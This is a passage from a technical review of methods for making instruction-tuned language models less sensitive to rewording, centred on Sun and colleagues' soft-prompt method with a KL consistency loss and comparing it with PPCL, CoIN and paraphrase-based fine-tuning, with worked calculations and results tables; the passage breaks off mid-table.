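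Sun and colleagues wrote three requests for each collection, asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the instructions. For Alpaca, one request was for a longer sentence, and another was for a new instruction "with equivalent meaning". Each Flan example combines the instruction and input in one text, so they asked GPT-4 to reword only the instruction. For Flan, GPT-4 always wrote its most probable continuation, which gives one paraphrase per request. With the originals, this makes 986 × 4 = 3,944 texts, consistent with the roughly 4,000 that Sun and colleagues mention elsewhere. For Alpaca, they allowed some randomness and kept the top three candidates, but it isn't clear whether they kept three per instruction or per request.

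The researchers judged the paraphrases informally and found them good enough, but didn't check each one for a change of meaning. This matters more in training than in testing, because a loss that rewards consistency trains the model to ignore every difference between an instruction and its paraphrase, including any that should change the answer. If GPT-4 dropped the words "answer with a letter" when paraphrasing an instruction, a test would count any resulting change in the answer as sensitivity to phrasing. Training on the same pair would teach the model to reply with a letter whether or not the instruction asks for one.

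### The loss

Each batch contains one example with its original instruction, called the reference, and the same example with paraphrased instructions. The training loss combines two terms:

L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_KL

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. At each position in the answer, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. In Sun and colleagues' diagram, this term uses only the predictions under the reference instruction.

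L_KL is the consistency loss. Let p(r, j) be the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at answer position j under the reference instruction, and p(i, j) the distribution under paraphrase i. With N texts in the batch, of which N − 1 are paraphrases,

L_KL = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(p(i, j) ‖ p(r, j))

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

The inner sum in the second formula runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Sun and colleagues fixed λ at 0.8, so the consistency loss has a weight of 0.8 and the cross-entropy loss 0.2.

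Comparing predictions position by position makes sense only if both texts contain the same answer up to that position. Otherwise, one phrasing might lead to "C" and another to "The answer is C", and the program would compare "C" with "The". The standard solution, teacher forcing, is to supply the correct answer up to position j − 1 and have the model predict only the next token, so the loss never compares two complete answers that the model wrote freely. Sun and colleagues mention teacher forcing for their fine-tuning experiments and presumably used it here too.

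Their formula adds up the KL divergence over all positions, so a long answer counts for more than a single letter. They don't specify whether they summed or averaged the cross-entropy. If they averaged it, as common training software does, the consistency loss would outweigh the cross-entropy by much more than four to one on long answers.

### One token, worked through

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the reference instruction, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under a paraphrase. Measured from the reference to the paraphrase, the divergence is

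KL(reference ‖ paraphrase) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 = 0.184

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. In the opposite direction,

KL(paraphrase ‖ reference) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.224 + 0.277 + 0.139 = 0.192

The printed loss puts the paraphrase first, which gives 0.192, while the label in the diagram beside it puts the reference first, which gives 0.184. These values are close, but the two directions can differ a lot when the model is confident under one phrasing. If the reference probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the paraphrase gives 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.57 with the paraphrase first and 0.62 with the reference first. The printed loss more heavily penalizes a paraphrase that raises the probability of tokens that had almost none under the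 reference. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose a direction, and the formula is probably the safer choice because it appears in the same form in the appendix.

### Why consistency alone isn't enough

The consistency loss is zero for a model that is wrong in the same way every time, and also for one that ignores its input. Suppose the first token in the example is correct. The table shows the combined loss at the starting point and for four ways training could make the two distributions identical.

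| Result | Probabilities, reference | Probabilities, paraphrase | Cross-entropy | KL | Combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.192 | 0.225 |
| Paraphrase moves to the reference | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Both move to the midpoint | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.120 |
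| All tokens equally likely | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.220 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2.996 | 0 | 0.599 |

The KL term can't distinguish the last four rows. The second row has the lowest cross-entropy of the four because the model stays confident in the correct token. Cross-entropy heavily penalises the confidently wrong model.

The midpoint row is possible because the soft prompt comes before both instructions, so adjusting it changes both sets of predictions. Training can therefore reduce the gap by making the reference predictions worse. Some consistency methods prevent this by treating the reference distribution as a fixed target, but Sun and colleagues don't mention doing so. They rely instead on the cross-entropy term, whose weight of 0.2 is so low that even a model giving every token equal probability has a slightly lower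 loss than the starting point (0.220 compared with 0.225). With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, such a collapse would raise the loss far more, but slightly less confident predictions could still reduce the total loss by bringing the results for the two phrasings closer together.

### Settings and the conflicting batch sizes

Sun and colleagues trained both soft prompts on eight A100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. Their list of settings omits the number of passes through the data.

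The paper gives conflicting batch sizes. Its list of settings gives 4 for both models, with gradient accumulation of 4, so the program combines four batches before each update. A batch of 4 fits the design well, since it holds one original and three paraphrases. But a table of computing requirements gives training batch sizes of 256 for Flan-T5-3B and 128 for Alpaca-7B.

If each of the eight processors handled its own batches of 4, an update would use 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 texts, which matches the table's entry for Alpaca-7B but doesn't explain the 256. The 128 could also be the batch size Sun and colleagues used when they fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 on the full Alpaca data.

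One pass through the 986 Flan examples and their paraphrases would take about 247 updates with 16 texts per update, or about 31 with 128. At the same learning rate, the soft prompt would move much further from its starting values with the smaller batches.

### Do similar predictions mean the same answer?

If the distributions under two phrasings are identical, the most probable answer is the same, but if they are only close, it may differ. The KL divergence shares this weakness with the POSIX index. In one of the two examples given for that index, A and C swap probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29. This changes the answer, but the divergence is only 0.0013. In the other, A drops from 0.95 to 0.55 and one other option takes up the rest. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.69 in the printed direction. Training would therefore penalize the second change far more than the first, even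 though only the first would affect a user.

A small divergence does keep an answer in first place if it was well ahead of the others. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, one token's lead over another can change by at most √(2 × KL). With a divergence of 0.005, that is 0.10, so the leading token stays in front if it was ahead by more than 10 percentage points. This holds for any two phrasings whose divergence is known to be that small. But training only lowers the average divergence on GPT-4's paraphrases of about 1,000 instructions, and only testing can show whether it also does so for a student's instruction on another task.

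### Similar outputs and similar internal states

The main loss compares output probabilities, not the vectors inside the model, though Sun and colleagues expected training to make those vectors more similar too. In the abstract, however, they write that they optimise the soft prompt to maximise the similarity between "representations" of equivalent instructions, which would normally mean the internal vectors. This wording appears in both the published ICLR record and the earlier versions.

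That expectation is reasonable for the last layer. The model calculates its output probabilities from the last layer's vector, so identical probabilities over a large vocabulary normally require almost identical vectors there. If the probabilities are only close, the vectors can differ more, in directions that have little effect on the output. In earlier layers, two phrasings could produce quite different vectors and still lead to the same prediction. This happened in Aissi and colleagues' household game, where training on all four formats made success rates more even without bringing the formats' vectors closer together.

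Sun and colleagues measured the internal distances only after training, using the same method as for the untreated models. These are the average distances in Flan-T5-3B from an unobserved phrasing to the nearest observed one.

| Tasks | Distance without the soft prompt | Distance with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 22.2 | 21.3 | −4% |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 22.4 | 23.0 | +3% |
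| BIG-bench, yes or no | 30.1 | 27.9 | −7% |
| BIG-bench, multi-class | 26.0 | 24.6 | −5% |

They conclude that the method brings observed and unobserved phrasings closer together, but the changes are small, and the distance grew for question answering. They also point out that the yes-or-no tasks had both the largest fall in distance and the largest gain in accuracy. In the other three groups, however, accuracy rose by almost the same small amount whether the distance fell or grew.

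A second comparison, between the full method and a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without the KL term, isolates the effect of that term better. The distance was smaller with the KL term on 13 of 14 datasets, so the term probably reduces it. However, the vector comes from just before the output, where a loss on the output has its most direct effect. A smaller distance there doesn't show that the model processes the two instructions more similarly from an early stage.

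One variant in the appendix does train on internal vectors. It penalises the squared difference between the soft prompt's vectors in the encoder's last layer under the original instruction and under a paraphrase. (The formula is printed with "argmax", which would drive the vectors apart, but this must be a mistake for "argmin".) Sun and colleagues note that this variant doesn't work for decoder-only models. In these models, the soft prompt's vectors don't depend on the instruction that follows, so the difference would be zero from the start and there would be nothing to learn.

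On MMLU, with the students' instructions, this variant was about as accurate as the main method (48.0% and 47.9%, compared with 47.5% for the untreated model). Sun and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that closer internal representations improve robustness, whichever loss produces them. But gains of half a point are too small to show that the two methods work in the same way. The ICLR workshop paper *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that aligning internal representations did far worse than having a model repair the instruction first, though it tested deliberately damaged instructions rather than natural rewordings.

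### Keeping different instructions apart

The consistency loss uses only pairs that should have the same answer, so it doesn't train the model to recognize which changes of wording matter. A soft prompt could therefore lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to instructions in general. Cross-entropy discourages this when the task isn't obvious from the input, but Kung and Peng's experiments with simplified definitions suggest that the task often is obvious.

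Sun and colleagues tried two ways of adding the missing pressure. In the first, each batch contains two different original instructions with paraphrases of each. The loss rewards a paraphrase for being close to its own original, r, and far from the other one, r′:

KL(p(i, j) ‖ p(r, j)) − KL(p(i, j) ‖ p(r′, j))

KL divergence has no upper bound, so the second part can keep lowering the loss long after the two instructions produce clearly different predictions. The only limits on this are the cross-entropy term and how much a few vectors can change a fixed model.

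The other attempt targeted negation. GPT-4 rewrote about 1,000 Flan examples so that each instruction asked for the opposite, and the researchers trained a soft prompt to move the predictions for these away from the predictions for the originals. The published formula subtracts a KL term that is already negative, and this extra minus sign would pull the two sets of predictions together. The experiment seems to have used the right sign, because Flan-T5-3B's accuracy on negated instructions, where lower is better, fell from 48.3% to 43.0%. The ordinary consistency loss only reduced it to 47.1%, so learning to treat paraphrases alike did little to teach the model to recognize when an instruction's meaning had changed.

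## How much does the soft-prompt method help?

With a soft prompt and the consistency loss, Flan-T5-3B gained 1.8 points of accuracy on the students' phrasings of BIG-bench tasks, and Alpaca-7B gained 3.7. On MMLU, the gains were 0.4 and 2.1 points. Accuracy on observed phrasings hardly changed, so the accuracy gap between the two kinds of phrasing narrowed for both models but didn't close.

### The four variants

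In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ways of using the same GPT-4 paraphrases. One trains a soft prompt without the KL term, the part of the loss that rewards consistency. The other two fine-tune all the model's weights, one with the KL term and one without. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | MMLU, observed | MMLU, unobserved | BIG-bench, observed | BIG-bench, unobserved |
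| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Flan-T5-3B**, untreated | 48.1 | 47.5 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.4 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL | 41.8 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 43.1 |
| Soft prompt | 48.1 | 47.6 | 55.9 | 52.1 |
| Soft prompt with KL | 48.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| **Alpaca-7B**, untreated | 41.9 | 39.7 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.3 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL | 39.7 | 40.2 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
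| Soft prompt | 42.1 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt with KL | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

One of the averages in the published table is wrong. For full fine-tuning with KL on MMLU, the table lists the average of 41.8 and 43.6 as 45.9, but it is 42.7. This variant therefore lowered Flan-T5-3B's average by 5.1 points, not the 1.9 printed in the table.

On BIG-bench, the full method narrowed the gap between observed and unobserved phrasings from 4.2 points to 2.2 for Flan-T5-3B, and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B. On MMLU, the gap fell from 0.6 to 0.2 for Flan-T5-3B and from 2.2 to 0.6 for Alpaca-7B. Nearly all of the narrowing came from better results on unobserved phrasings. Full fine-tuning of Flan-T5-3B eliminated the gap on MMLU, but it did so by lowering accuracy on both kinds of phrasing by more than seven points.

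On BIG-bench, the models without soft prompts still did better with phrasings seen in training than the models with soft prompts did with the students' phrasings, by 2.4 points for Flan-T5-3B and 1.0 for Alpaca-7B. Someone who can look up the training instructions might therefore gain more by copying their style than by training a soft prompt, but users who don't know what the model was trained on can't do this.

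The July 2023 version of *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* concludes that the method improves results "consistently (though modestly)". The version under review at ICLR reports the same accuracies but omits "though modestly", and the abstract in the ICLR record also claims a consistent improvement. "Modestly" was fair, especially for Flan-T5-3B on MMLU, where the 0.4-point gain is about 56 questions out of 14,000.

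### What each part contributes

The soft prompt alone changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either direction. It was trained to produce correct answers on examples from the models' own training collections, and both models had probably already learned what they could from those examples.

Adding the KL term raised accuracy on unobserved phrasings by between 0.3 and 3.6 points in all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks, and two kinds of training). In seven of the eight, it helped unobserved phrasings more than observed ones. This is good evidence that training for consistency has a benefit that training on extra paraphrases doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if the comparisons were independent, but they share the same paraphrases and test questions.

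Full fine-tuning made both models worse. Flan-T5-3B lost between 7.4 and 9.6 points without the KL term, and Alpaca-7B lost between 0.6 and 3.2. Sun and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a small new dataset damages what a model has already learned. They tested this by training Flan-T5-3B and the original T5, which has had no instruction tuning, on the roughly 4,000 paraphrased texts for 25 passes. The loss on held-out data fell for T5, which shows that the texts contain something to learn, but rose almost continuously for Flan-T5-3B.

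This explains the damage, but it also suggests that the fine-tuning baseline was poorly tuned. When held-out loss rises almost from the start, the usual response is to stop early, lower the learning rate, or mix in some of the original training data. Sun and colleagues report one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, throughout this comparison. When they fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 on the Alpaca data, they used 2 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times lower. A rate that suits a few new vectors can be far too high for billions of weights that already work. The comparison shows that a soft prompt is hard to break under these settings, but not that it beats careful fine-tuning.

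Repeating the instruction tuning with the paraphrases included reduced Alpaca-7B's gap on MMLU only from 2.2 points to 2.1, while the soft prompt with KL reduced it to 0.6. For Flan-T5-3B, the gap was 0.5 after retraining and 0.2 with the soft prompt. The Flan-T5-3B result is a weak test because retraining used 4.4 billion tokens, while the soft prompt's training data had only 390,000. If retraining added the same texts, they made up less than 0.01% of the total. The equivalent share for Alpaca-7B is about 7%, so that comparison is fairer.

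### Better and worse paraphrases

The benefit also depends on the source of the training paraphrases. Sun and colleagues trained two more soft prompts for Flan-T5-3B, one on paraphrases from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and one on paraphrases from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the table, overlap is the ROUGE-2 score between a paraphrase and the original instruction, so a higher value means less rewording.

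| Source of paraphrases | Average length in tokens | Overlap with original | BIG-bench, observed | BIG-bench, unobserved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated model | | | 56.1% | 51.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 165 | 45.8 | 55.9% | 53.7% | 2.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 154 | 47.2 | 55.4% | 53.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 286 | 55.3 | 55.4% | 50.8% | 4.6 |

With Llama 2's paraphrases, the method made the model slightly worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between paraphrase sources to the diversity and quality of the paraphrases. Llama 2's were much longer than the others but still overlapped more with the originals, so many may have been the original instruction with extra text around it. Three sources are too few to establish which property matters, but the result shows that the KL term isn't enough by itself. Anyone using the method would need to check the paraphrases,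 and Sun and colleagues' informal check of GPT-4's may not be enough for paraphrases written by a weaker model.

The exact form of the loss mattered less. On MMLU with unobserved phrasings, the model scored 47.9% with the ordinary KL term and 47.7% with the contrastive version, which also pushes apart the predictions for unrelated instructions.

### Less variation between phrasings

The consistency loss penalises disagreement between phrasings, so a fall in variation between phrasings is more direct evidence that it works than a rise in average accuracy. The table gives the standard deviation across the students' phrasings, in points.

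| Training | Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench | Alpaca-7B, MMLU | Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 0.9 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.4 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL | 0.2 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Soft prompt | 0.8 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Soft prompt with KL | 0.4 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the KL term to the soft prompt cut the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings by 40% to 50% in every column. A user who writes only one instruction benefits from this as well as from the higher average. If accuracy is normally distributed across phrasings, the worst of ten would be expected to score about 34% on a typical BIG-bench task with the original Alpaca-7B, and about 41% with the soft prompt and KL term. That is a gain of nearly seven points, compared with 3.7 for the average phrasing.

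The BIG-bench figures for Flan-T5-3B need some caution, because the untreated model's results differ from those in the rest of the study. Averaged over the 14 datasets, its accuracy in the main results is 60.6% on observed phrasings and 57.0% on unobserved ones, but in the comparison of variants it is 56.1% and 51.9%. The standard deviation is 9.6 in the comparison, but averages 6.5 across the three BIG-bench groups in the main results. If 6.5 is right, the fall to 5.9 is small.

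Alpaca-7B's results agree much better, with accuracies within a point of the averages over datasets and a standard deviation of 5.5 that matches exactly. Sun and colleagues may have used a different selection of tasks or examples for Flan-T5-3B in this comparison. The changes are still meaningful if they used the same selection for every variant, but the evidence from Alpaca-7B is more dependable.

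These standard deviations measure how much accuracy varies over whole datasets, so they can't show how often the answer to a single question still changes. The KL term compares predictions example by example, so it should reduce these changes too, but checking that would require measuring answer consistency or local variance.

### Most of the gain came from a few tasks

Sun and colleagues break down the improvement for Flan-T5-3B by type of task. The table compares this improvement with the accuracy the model lost on unobserved phrasings without the soft prompt, and with the change in distance between the internal vectors for observed and unobserved phrasings.

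| Tasks | Loss before training | Gain from the method | Share recovered | Change in distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 50% | −0.9 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 3.0 points | 0.4 points | 13% | +0.6 |
| BIG-bench, yes or no | 5.5 points | 4.2 points | 76% | −2.2 |
| BIG-bench, multi-class | 3.5 points | 0.3 points | 9% | −1.4 |

The four yes-or-no datasets account for about four fifths of the gain on BIG-bench. On the other ten, the model recovered little of what it had lost. Much of the yes-or-no gain could come from Winowhy, where the untreated model had lost 16.3 points, but the group averages aren't enough to confirm this.

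The same could be true of Alpaca-7B. Its largest loss by far was 33.3 points on VitaminC, possibly because it gave the same verdict for nearly every claim. If the soft prompt had corrected only that and fully restored accuracy on VitaminC, the average over 14 datasets would have risen by 2.4 points, about two thirds of the reported gain of 3.7.

Sun and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant for both models (paired t-tests, p < 0.05). They don't specify what they paired. If they paired datasets, the test partly accounts for gains that vary across datasets, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs because it treats the trained soft prompt as fixed.

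### Do closer internal vectors explain the gain?

Sun and colleagues argue that the method works by bringing the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions closer together, and they cite the yes-or-no tasks as evidence. Across the four groups in the table, the correlation between the fall in distance between these representations and the gain in accuracy is about 0.68. With four data points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.32).

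The correlation also depends entirely on the yes-or-no tasks. These tasks had the most lost accuracy to recover, which alone could explain their large gain, regardless of distance.

In a separate analysis, 25 passes of full fine-tuning without the KL term moved the vectors for observed and unobserved phrasings further apart, while accuracy fell in the main comparison. This fits the explanation, but forgetting could have caused both changes. Comparing the change in distance with the change in accuracy on each of the 14 datasets would be a better test, though it would still show only a correlation.

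A repeat of the test with six kinds of instruction raises another doubt. It used Flan-T5-3B, while the original used the 11-billion-parameter version. The table omits negated instructions, on which the treated model improved only slightly.

| Instruction | Untreated | Soft prompt with KL | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest observed instruction | 58.1% | 60.5% | +2.4 |
| Students' | 55.3% | 56.7% | +1.4 |
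| Observed instruction for the wrong task | 52.2% | 54.2% | +2.0 |
| Task designer's | 44.2% | 47.1% | +2.9 |
| Nonsensical | 30.6% | 38.0% | +7.4 |

Here the gap between the closest observed instruction and the students' instructions widened, from 2.8 points to 3.8. Sun and colleagues mention a different gap, between the wrong instruction and the task designer's, which narrowed from 8.0 points to 7.1. Scores had standard deviations of about 2 to 9 points across instructions, so neither change is large enough to mean much.

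The biggest improvement was on instructions that have nothing to do with the task, such as a demand from street raccoons. A better understanding of equivalent instructions would not explain this improvement. The soft prompt may instead have taught the model to infer the task from the input and the answer options, regardless of the instruction. This is an easy way to lower a consistency loss, and it would also help with odd phrasings of a valid instruction.

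But with negated instructions, the model gave the usual answers slightly less often. If it were simply ignoring instructions, it should have ignored the "not" as well and given those answers more often. A soft prompt trained on negated instructions, without the paraphrases, also raised accuracy with nonsensical instructions, to 35.7%. This suggests that much of that gain comes from having a trained soft prompt at all, rather than from learning that paraphrases are equivalent.

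### What the tests leave open

The version under review at ICLR contains no repeated training runs. Each result for a treated model appears to come from one soft prompt, and another, trained from different starting values or on the examples in a different order, might do better or worse. The gains for Alpaca-7B are probably large enough that they would remain with a different soft prompt, but the gain of 0.4 points for Flan-T5-3B on MMLU might not.

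Alpaca-7B is also the largest model that Sun and colleagues trained with the method. They tested T0++, Flan-T5-11B and Alpaca-13B only without it. They report no results with the method on summarization or translation. All the gains above come from tasks where the model chooses among listed answers, so they don't show whether a soft prompt trained this way makes free-form writing more consistent or lowers its quality.

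### An earlier soft prompt that raised accuracy but not consistency

A year earlier, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) had added soft prompts to an instruction-tuned model, mainly to make it more accurate. In *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, they kept the weights of the 3-billion-parameter T0 fixed and trained a separate soft prompt for each of 230 templates from T0's training data. Each soft prompt has about 204,000 numbers, or 0.007% of the model's size.

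To choose a soft prompt for a new task, the program takes some unlabelled inputs from the task and searches a library of training examples for the most similar ones. Each example belongs to one of the 230 soft prompts. The program finds the soft prompt that comes up most often among the matches and places it before every input for the new task. A variant blends several of the most frequent soft prompts, weighted by how often each came up.

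Ye and colleagues' soft-prompt method raised average accuracy by 2.39 points on 14 BIG-bench tasks. This gain is similar in size to the one Sun and colleagues found, but it doesn't show whether the method helps with rephrased instructions, because each task had only one instruction. Ye and colleagues also tested 11 other datasets with about ten templates each, which allows a comparison across phrasings.

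| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 (3 billion parameters) | 51.22% | 3.62 |
| One retrieved soft prompt | 53.24% | 3.62 |
| Blend of several | 53.24% | 3.30 |

A single retrieved soft prompt raised accuracy by two points but did not change the variation between templates, so a soft prompt can improve a model without making it less sensitive to wording. Blending several soft prompts reduced the variation by about 9%, far less than the 40% to 50% reduction from the KL term in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

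Ye and colleagues also found that retrieving a soft prompt trained on the same answer-choice format mattered more than retrieving one trained on a similar task. This is consistent with the idea that soft prompts mostly specify what kind of answer the model should give.

Their results also show why repeated runs would be useful. When they trained a soft prompt directly on each test task, with up to 5,000 labelled examples, accuracy fell on all ten datasets where this was possible. They note that prompt tuning is known to be unstable with little data or few training steps. Sun and colleagues used only about 1,000 examples, plus their paraphrases.

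### Later tests of the idea

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Sun and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, which tests a method modelled on theirs with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5. But this method trains small adapter modules inside the model instead of a soft prompt, and aligns vectors from the middle layer instead of output probabilities. The study also uses instructions with typing errors or badly chosen replacement words instead of natural rephrasings.

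They measured the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when someone damages the instruction:

drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction / accuracy with the original)

| | Without alignment | With alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.2% | 12.5% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Replaced words | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Typing errors | 7.7% | 5.3% |

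Alignment reduced the drop by about a third on average, for both models and both kinds of damage. This supports training a model to treat two versions of an instruction alike, and extends the idea to a 2024 model. But the training pairs also used damaged instructions, some of them from PromptBench, which supplied the test instructions too. The researchers left paraphrasing for future work, so their results can't confirm that the method helps with ordinary rewording.

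Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use trained vectors for nearly the opposite purpose. They first train a small shift in the model's internal vectors that acts like a difficult paraphrase, constrained to keep the meaning roughly the same. They then train the model's own weights to answer well despite the shift, and repeat the two steps. On RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of paraphrased requests, this raised the win rate on the worst phrasing by 0.5 to 4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model works without the trained vectors.

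*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which proposes a different training method, states in its review of earlier work that the soft-prompt method consistently improves robustness to new phrasings. The evidence for that is still the original experiment on two models from 2022 and 2023.

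## How do other ways of reducing sensitivity compare?

Several other training methods can make a model less sensitive to wording, but the elaborate ones often do no better than training on many phrasings. Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis compares the main kinds under the same conditions. Training on all the phrasings shuffled together gave the best scores on three of four models, while a method with a consistency loss did well on one model and badly on two. Other methods, such as taking a vote over several phrasings, need no training but require more computation for every task or query.

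### Training on more phrasings

Data methods change only the training data. Each example appears under several instructions with the same answer, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The P3 volunteers wrote their phrasings by hand, but later projects use a language model to write them. In PAFT (Wei and colleagues, 2025), as Sadrieh describes it, a commercial model writes the phrasings, and training uses one of them for a fixed number of steps before moving to the next.

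In the RoParQ study, Choi fine-tuned models on paraphrased questions and had them reason before answering. He reports that small models trained this way became about as consistent as much larger models that weren't. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on rewordings they generated made models more accurate on paraphrased factual questions. Both studies reworded the questions rather than the instructions.

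Their measurements also show that useful paraphrases are hard to get. Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 99% of the time, but only 5% of its paraphrases scored above 0.9 for diversity, so most would teach a model little. DeepSeek-V3 preserved the meaning 96% of the time, and 55% of its paraphrases scored above 0.9. The 3-billion-parameter generator that Yu and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 80% on diversity, but it changed the meaning of about one question in eight.

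### Penalising different outputs

Consistency methods add a term to the loss, as Sun and colleagues' soft prompt does, but most of them train the model's own weights. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou et al., 2022) does this without labelled answers, which is convenient for a new task. Sadrieh describes the method as using the model's predictions under one phrasing as the training labels for another. But if the model makes the same mistake under most phrasings, the training can spread that mistake to the other phrasings.

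PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) does use labelled answers. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, developed it for voice assistants, where a model has to identify what the user wants (the intent) and pick out details like dates and times (the slots). Each training example has a clean request and a changed version of it. The loss has three parts:

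L = λ₁ L_C + λ₂ L_P + λ₃ L_JS

L_C and L_P are the cross-entropy on the clean and the changed request. L_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions p and q for the two requests:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In the one-token example of the soft-prompt loss, it is 0.046, while the KL divergence was 0.192.

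If the paraphrase changes the length of the answer, the positions in the two answers no longer match, so Qiang and colleagues average the distributions over all positions in each answer and compare the two averages. Averaging ignores order, so an answer that labels a date and then a time looks almost the same as one that labels the time first.

They report that PPCL recovers an average of 59% of the performance lost on intents and 69% of that lost on slots across three kinds of change: paraphrases, synonyms, and words that sound alike ("give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite"). The table covers only paraphrases, with LLaMA-7B on the MASSIVE dataset. Before mitigation, paraphrasing lowered performance by 8.6% on intents and 16.1% on slots, relative to the clean requests.

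| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Loss recovered, intents | Loss recovered, slots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency term only | 9% | 6% |
| 6,000 paraphrased examples | 31% | 45% |
| Both (PPCL) | 57% | 60% |
| 50,000 paraphrased examples | 57% | 74% |

(The accuracies listed for intents imply a drop of only 3.1%. The clean accuracy of 82.78% is probably a misprint for 87.78%, which would give 8.6%.)

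PPCL's consistency term does little by itself, and most of the benefit comes from training on the paraphrases. Adding the term when training on the 6,000 examples helps, but training on 50,000 examples without it works as well on intents and better on slots. PPCL therefore mainly reduces the number of paraphrases needed.

This kind of training can teach a model to ignore real differences in meaning. In one error that Qiang and colleagues count as repaired, the clean request is "create an alarm for today at ten am" and the paraphrase is "set a reminder for today at ten am". The original model treated the paraphrase as a calendar request, but after PPCL it set an alarm for both. The pair had passed an automatic check for similar meaning, but alarms and reminders are different functions on most phones, so the original model may have been right.

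### Pulling internal vectors together

Contrastive methods compare the model's internal vectors instead of its outputs. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, call their method CoIN. For each example, training uses a positive (the same input and answer under a paraphrased instruction) and several negatives (the same instruction with a different input and answer). Let h, h⁺ and hⱼ⁻ be the model's vectors for the example, the positive and the negatives, and let sim be cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is

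L_ctr = −ln [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and two negatives have 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.14. If the positive and the first negative swap similarities, the loss is 2.14.

The full loss adds this to the cross-entropy, L_ent:

L = L_ent + min(λ, L_ent / L_ctr) × L_ctr

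The ratio scales the contrastive part to the size of the cross-entropy, and λ (set to 1,000) caps the scaling. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the text calls λ an upper bound, so "max" must be a mistake.

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca further on 52,000 examples from 25 Flan datasets, each with an original and a paraphrased instruction. They tested it on ten language-understanding datasets, using six new instructions per dataset in five versions. The middle column of results is the fairest baseline for CoIN because that model was trained on the same data without the contrastive loss.

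| Test instructions | Alpaca | Same data, ordinary loss | CoIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
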